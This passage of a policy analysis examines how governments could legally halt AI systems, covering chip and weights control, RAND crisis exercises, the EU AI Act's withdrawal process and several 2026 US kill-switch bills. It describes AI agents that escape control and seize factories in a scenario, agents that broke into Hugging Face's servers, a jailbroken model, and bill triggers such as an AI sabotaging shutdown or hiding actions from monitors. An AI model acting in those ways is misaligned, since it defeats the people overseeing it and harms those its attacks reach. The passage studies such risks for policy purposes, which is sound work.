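The capacities in the table may become harder to build. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) identifies 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI later. Barnett rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. Most of his argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it.

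Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but running the finished model may take only a few. A government that wants to prevent people from using a dangerous model, and not only from training one, therefore has to watch small clusters of chips as well as large ones.

Deleting the model may not solve the problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an inexpensive hard drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival government. A stop order can avoid these difficulties if it comes before training finishes, because the finished weights do not yet exist.

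Better training methods could weaken even an early ban. Estimates of how quickly such improvements reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability range from 3 to 60 times a year. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and that the law lets people own eight chips without monitoring, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. At the slower rate, eight chips would be enough after about eight and a half years:

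100,000 / 3^8.6 ≈ 8.

At the faster rate, it would take about two years and four months. Both figures depend on progress continuing steadily and on training taking as long as it does now. Barnett concludes that a lasting ban would also have to restrict research, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

The political developments on his list are easier to reverse, though some could still prove difficult. AI companies may gain enough money and influence to defeat a ban, and people may come to depend on AI at work or for companionship. An order against a model that hospitals had used for three years would be much more disruptive than the one against Fable.

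Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return, and he recommends acting early for that reason. This is sensible if acting early requires giving up little, but the same argument would apply whether the danger was two years away or fifty, so a government can't use it to decide how much to give up now.

He proposes starting with relatively cheap measures, such as tracking chips, paying for research on monitoring, and requiring companies to report what their models can do. Another of these measures is to limit direct chip sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large cloud companies. That would make chips easier to find, but it would also give those few companies more power over everyone else, which seems a bigger drawback than he suggests.

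### Cost, feasibility and misuse

A halt would delay medical and scientific benefits along with the dangers. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this but expect many benefits of narrower AI systems to remain available. They also concede that their measures would significantly expand governments' authority over AI, but they argue that regulating dangerous systems after companies have built them would be much more intrusive, if it worked at all.

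Even some of the early measures are very intrusive. One is to track important researchers, possibly including their location, to check that they haven't joined a secret project. According to the list, this measure faces no technical obstacle, but a government could use the same information to intimidate critics or help a favoured company. Many observers suspected a grudge behind the order against Anthropic, and officials had far less power over the company then than these proposals would give them.

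Attackers can also target a shutdown mechanism. Perez warns that if a system obeys anyone who plausibly claims authority, a criminal could take control of it as easily as an official could halt it. He wants the equipment that checks a stop command to be independent of the AI system, so that the system can't decide for itself whether to obey.

Another proposal is to make chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their permission to run. Officials could then stop a chip without finding it, which would avoid one of the hardest steps in an emergency. But whoever controlled the renewals could shut down a company's or a country's chips by not renewing their permission, and a failure in the renewal system could do the same by accident.

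Many specialists doubt that governments will adopt strong measures. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American experts in three rounds in early 2025. They were not very optimistic that most of the 11 kinds of measure they considered were feasible or desirable, and they became more sceptical with each round. They answered more than a year before the Fable order, and some might now be less sceptical about feasibility.

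*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States better able to withstand whatever effects advanced AI has, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. This strategy is a form of mobilization, so it makes most sense for dangers that defences can contain.

### Crisis exercises

RAND, an American policy research organization, has also run role-playing exercises about an AI crisis. In these "Day After" exercises, players usually act as senior national security officials advising the president. Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in roughly its first year.

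*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, which began in spring 2025. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

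Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior American officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of people with government experience.

The players' advice depended mainly on who they blamed for the attack. They thought the United States might have to prepare for war over Taiwan if China had attacked, but would need China's help to lock down networks if the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. It could hardly do both, so the players wanted a faster way to identify who was responsible. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

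All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure. They doubted that the government could do this, because the government didn't know which machines were at risk and would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made or operated them. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into products, which raised concerns about security and civil rights. In the second half, the players proposed ways of fighting back that ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

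Every group also discussed backup systems for essential services, and in every group at least some players wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during the attack. So even in a scenario about AI out of control, the players did not treat stopping AI as a complete response, which counts against premise 3.

The exercises show what people intend to do or are willing to recommend in a conference room, but not how well a government would perform. In the scenario, no company sues, no judge grants a stay, and nobody has to find an actual machine and turn it off. The organizers also decided that investigators would identify the attacker within a week. Even the Fable order, which real officials carried out, needed only one company's cooperation.

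In another RAND scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, while an American company says it already has AGI and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting lead recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Because the company is asking for support, bypassing those procedures could speed up a payment just as easily as a prohibition.

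*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in a scenario about AI and biological weapons asked for better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, earlier warning of outbreaks and more intelligence work. A government would have to build these capacities before it could issue a well-targeted stop order.

In spring 2025, the Canadian government's Privy Council Office also helped run a full-day exercise on possible AI futures, co-hosted by CIGI, a Canadian research institute. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments immediately start assessing and addressing the most challenging of these futures.

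*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic approach, which is to list many possible crises and rate each thing a government can do against each of them. The paper tries this on four severe kinds of threat. Officials using the method don't have to predict which crisis will happen, a question on which experts disagree enormously. But the ratings are still judgements made at a desk. A drill in which officials timed the shutdown of a real data centre would be better evidence of how fast they could act.

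## Laws and bills that give governments power to halt AI

Few governments have clear legal power to order a data centre to shut down, so officials who wanted to measure how long a real shutdown takes would probably need the owner's permission. Perez examined forty texts that govern AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully explains how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

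Some of these texts treat stopping mainly as a matter of equipment. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. Perez uses an accident near Boston in February 2026 to show how little a button can achieve. A man fell and got caught in an escalator. The law required a marked stop button and let anyone press it, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

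Deciding to stop an escalator is easy because the danger is obvious and stopping is usually safe. A law on AI must also specify who may order a stop, on what evidence and how quickly, what right of appeal applies, and when the system can restart.

### Powers already in force

The European Commission has had a power of this kind since 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can require a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A case would typically go through these steps:

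1. A panel of independent scientists alerts the Commission that a model may pose a risk across the EU.
2. The Commission's AI Office asks the company for documents.
3. If the documents aren't enough, or the office wants to investigate the risk directly, it consults a board of national representatives and evaluates the model itself.
4. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
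5. Otherwise the Commission requests the restriction, withdrawal or recall. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, but the Commission can skip this in an urgent case.

A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

The Act sets no overall deadline for these steps, so an order could take weeks or more than a year. It also doesn't specify the conditions under which a withdrawn model could return. Italy's order against ChatGPT took ten days because data protection law let the authority act first and negotiate afterwards. The Commission's power covers only models on the European market, so it could withdraw a model there but couldn't end a training run in California.

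The United States has no equivalent. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of new models. Section 3(c), which Perez quotes, says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing them. Preclearance means official approval in advance. The closest the order comes to a power to halt AI is an instruction to the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

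Section 3(c) didn't prevent the Commerce Department from acting against Anthropic later that month, because it left existing powers in place. But it created no new power, and the order gave the department no legal support for acting. State AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose things, but they don't let officials halt a system.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order an AI company to limit or shut down a system. The secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American computer networks. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

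The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at the prices American cloud companies charge. It applies only to companies that offer such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new company with a dangerous model and no sales would fall outside the bill, although the department could change the definitions by rule.

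The secretary could issue an order after any of four kinds of incident:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

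Only the third requires that someone has been harmed, so the secretary could sometimes act before anyone is hurt. But an incident must already have occurred, so officials couldn't order a stop merely because tests suggested that a model might help someone design a virus.

The bill probably wouldn't have authorized the June order against Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into giving help it should have refused, but the model hadn't resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused known damage. A government lawyer could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, but that reading would make every successful jailbreak a loss of control, and it is hard to believe Congress would want that.

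Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Neither has to agree, so the bill adds no veto players in Tsebelis's terms. The consultation could take an hour. Once the order is issued, the company must carry it out, preserve the model weights and records of the system's activity, and tell users how the order affects them. Inspectors check that the company has complied.

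A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order remains in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't prevent that court from granting a stay.

A company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, in each case after notice and a hearing. A company that barely qualifies, with annual sales of $500 million, takes in about $1.4 million a day and couldn't afford the larger penalty for long, but one with annual sales of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which might worry the larger company more than the penalty.

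The bill lists stopping a model from answering, cutting off users and shutting the system down, but it doesn't mention training, so it is doubtful that the government could use it to halt a training run. It also sets no end date for an order and no conditions for restarting, so a company would have to ask the secretary what would end the order.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

Lieu and Moran introduced their AI kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) discusses whether the bill would cover such an incident.

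OpenAI presumably passes the revenue test, but it is less certain that the bill covers the models involved in the attack. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), these included both a GPT model and one that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill's text requires the company to offer systems to others, but it defines the technology only by the cost of its computing power, so if a company qualifies because of its public models, its unreleased ones may count too. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only the systems that a company offers to others.

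The bigger obstacle is that the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. OpenAI could say that the whole episode took place during an internal evaluation in which it prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks. The government could reply that the bill describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers weren't part of one. The government has the better argument about red-teaming, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could rely on that phrase. Congress could remove most of the doubt by excluding a test only while it stays contained.

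Even a perfectly drafted bill wouldn't have stopped this attack, which had ended at least a week before OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so OpenAI could have waited until 4 August. An order could still have helped after that by making OpenAI shut down any agents still running and letting inspectors confirm it.

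### Rival bills

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill. Their bill gives the emergency power to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as a "present or impending" risk, so the secretary could act before an incident occurs. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later modifications by the developer.

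Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, such an order could lapse after about 45 days, and a final order would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable. Wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act covers training runs and gives a company some idea of when an order will end.

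It also seems a better fit for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets the bill's reporting rules as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment, even if it does no damage. But the secretary would still need to find a catastrophic risk before issuing an order.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas), would have Congress itself order a halt. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for safe development. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty",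 presumably forced dissolution.

The pause would require no finding about a particular model, so a timid or captured official could not prevent it by failing to act. Its length would depend on how fast the new agency wrote rules. If the agency were as slow as OSHA, whose major rules took 93 months on average, the pause would last almost eight years. A president who liked the pause could prolong it by not appointing anyone to run the agency.

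| | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | European Commission | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | Congress |
| Evidence | Usually an evaluation of the model | An incident that has occurred | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | None for the pause |
| Speed | No overall deadline | Immediate after consultation | Provisional order on a preliminary finding | When the law takes effect |
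| Covers training | No | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| When operation may resume | Not stated | Not stated | When the order lapses, unless renewed | When an agency has set rules |

The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would have required AI developers to build a shutdown mechanism and control it themselves, without giving the government power to order a stop. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected the proposal because he thought another study would cause further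 delay.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by the start of December. Lieu's was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and he wanted a vote before the Congress ended on 3 January. Any bill that fails to pass by then expires, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

The FRONTIER Act, which contains an emergency power, went to two House committees, but a dispute between its sponsors over state laws is holding it up. The original version would stop states from imposing some new duties on AI developers. Trahan now wants to override only state rules that are weaker than the federal ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes.

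Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), introduced it in both chambers that month. Kennedy could still take his bill through the ordinary process, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that wider bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by the end of September.

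The Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the prospects for some of these bills. But they hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills. Trump also promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators. A bill giving the government power to halt AI therefore still needs substantial Republican support.

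### The arguments over a new power

One argument for a new law is that existing ones are poorly suited to halting AI. The obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act, which helped Operation Warp Speed's vaccine makers get supplies. Its main parts let the president make companies put defence contracts first, let the government pay firms to produce critical goods, and let officials gather information and arrange voluntary agreements. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) conclude that none of these clearly allows the government even to make a company submit a model for testing. They don't discuss shutdowns, but their reasoning applies more strongly there, since the Act is meant to get things made.

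The War Production Board closed the gold mines in 1942 under a power to allocate scarce materials, and the Defense Production Act gives the president a similar power. An aggressive reading of the Act might let the president allocate computing power away from a dangerous training run. But judges deferred more to the government during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court's rulings on evictions and workplace vaccination suggest that it would now want clearer authorization from Congress.

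In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) agree that Congress must pass a new law. They think courts would probably let the government require companies to get approval before training or releasing a model. Restricting publication of AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Their main worry about an approval system is slow rulemaking. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones before the rule takes effect. The Kill Switch Act gives the homeland security department 90 days to write its first rules and requires new ones every year, but it doesn't exempt the department from this process. The department could easily miss the first deadline, or still be defending one year's rules when the next year's are due. An exemption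 would let it issue binding rules first and consider comments afterwards. But outsiders would lose an early chance to point out mistakes, and the drilling moratorium shows how damaging a badly explained decision can be.

The emergency power in Lieu's bill doesn't seem to depend on those rules. A secretary could apparently use it the day the bill became law, although a company might not yet be able to comply quickly.

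Opponents also fear that a government would use the power against companies it dislikes. Under Lieu's bill, the president can fire the official who decides, and that official doesn't have to publish the evidence. The secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline. These gaps are a serious weakness, given that many people suspected the June order of being political. Requiring a written finding, as the FRONTIER Act does, and setting a short expiry date would reduce the danger without delaying the first order.

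Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. Lieu introduced a bill with that name the next day.

Supporters can answer that officials already stop AI models, using laws that do not mention AI and procedures that outsiders cannot follow. Lieu said that the government needs "clear authority and process", and Anthropic's complaint about the June order supports him on this point.

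Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects for a different reason. He told NBC News that AI systems don't yet seize computers and become impossible to shut down, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. But a government may need to halt a system that is doing exactly what its user tells it, so the power to halt AI would be useful even if no system resists being shut down. His case for monitoring is stronger, because in the week after the Hugging Face attack nobody knew whose agents had carried it out.

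### How much order time a new law would save

Earlier cases suggest that governments issue orders faster when they already have the legal authority, but how much time a new law would save depends on whether an existing one already covers the situation. In June 2026 the export-control law seemed to apply, and the order came about a day after Amazon's warning, so a new law could hardly have produced an order much faster.

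The time saved would be much greater where no existing power applies. If officials wanted to stop an American company's American staff from using an unreleased model, export controls on foreigners wouldn't help, so Congress would have to act. The TikTok law, which had unusually broad support, took 50 days from its introduction to the president's signature. The Kill Switch Act had been in Congress for 131 days by 1 December. If the FRONTIER Act were in force, the commerce secretary might issue a provisional order within days. Standing authority would plausibly save between several weeks and several years in such a case.

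Legal power to halt AI wouldn't shorten the time officials spend deciding whether a danger is real. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX but let it fly for 135 days after the first crash. A law that requires an incident before officials can act, as Lieu's does, could encourage them to wait for one.

A new law might also slow the government down. In the steel seizure case, Congress had already considered the problem and chosen a different remedy, which counted against President Truman. The Kill Switch Act has no clause preserving older powers, so a company facing another order like the one in June could argue that Congress had set the conditions for shutting down an AI model and that the government hadn't met them. Adding a one-sentence clause to preserve those powers would fix this.

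An express shutdown power may do more to help orders survive in court than to speed them up, because a court could see that Congress had meant to allow shutdowns. But OSHA also had express emergency power, and courts still blocked most of its challenged standards, sometimes because the agency couldn't prove the danger. An order based on "imminent catastrophic risk" could be challenged on the same ground, especially when the evidence is a forecast about a new model. It is easier to prove that a system has already sabotaged a shutdown or killed ten people. Orders under Lieu's bill would therefore probably hold up better in court than orders under the FRONTIER Act, but they would often come later.
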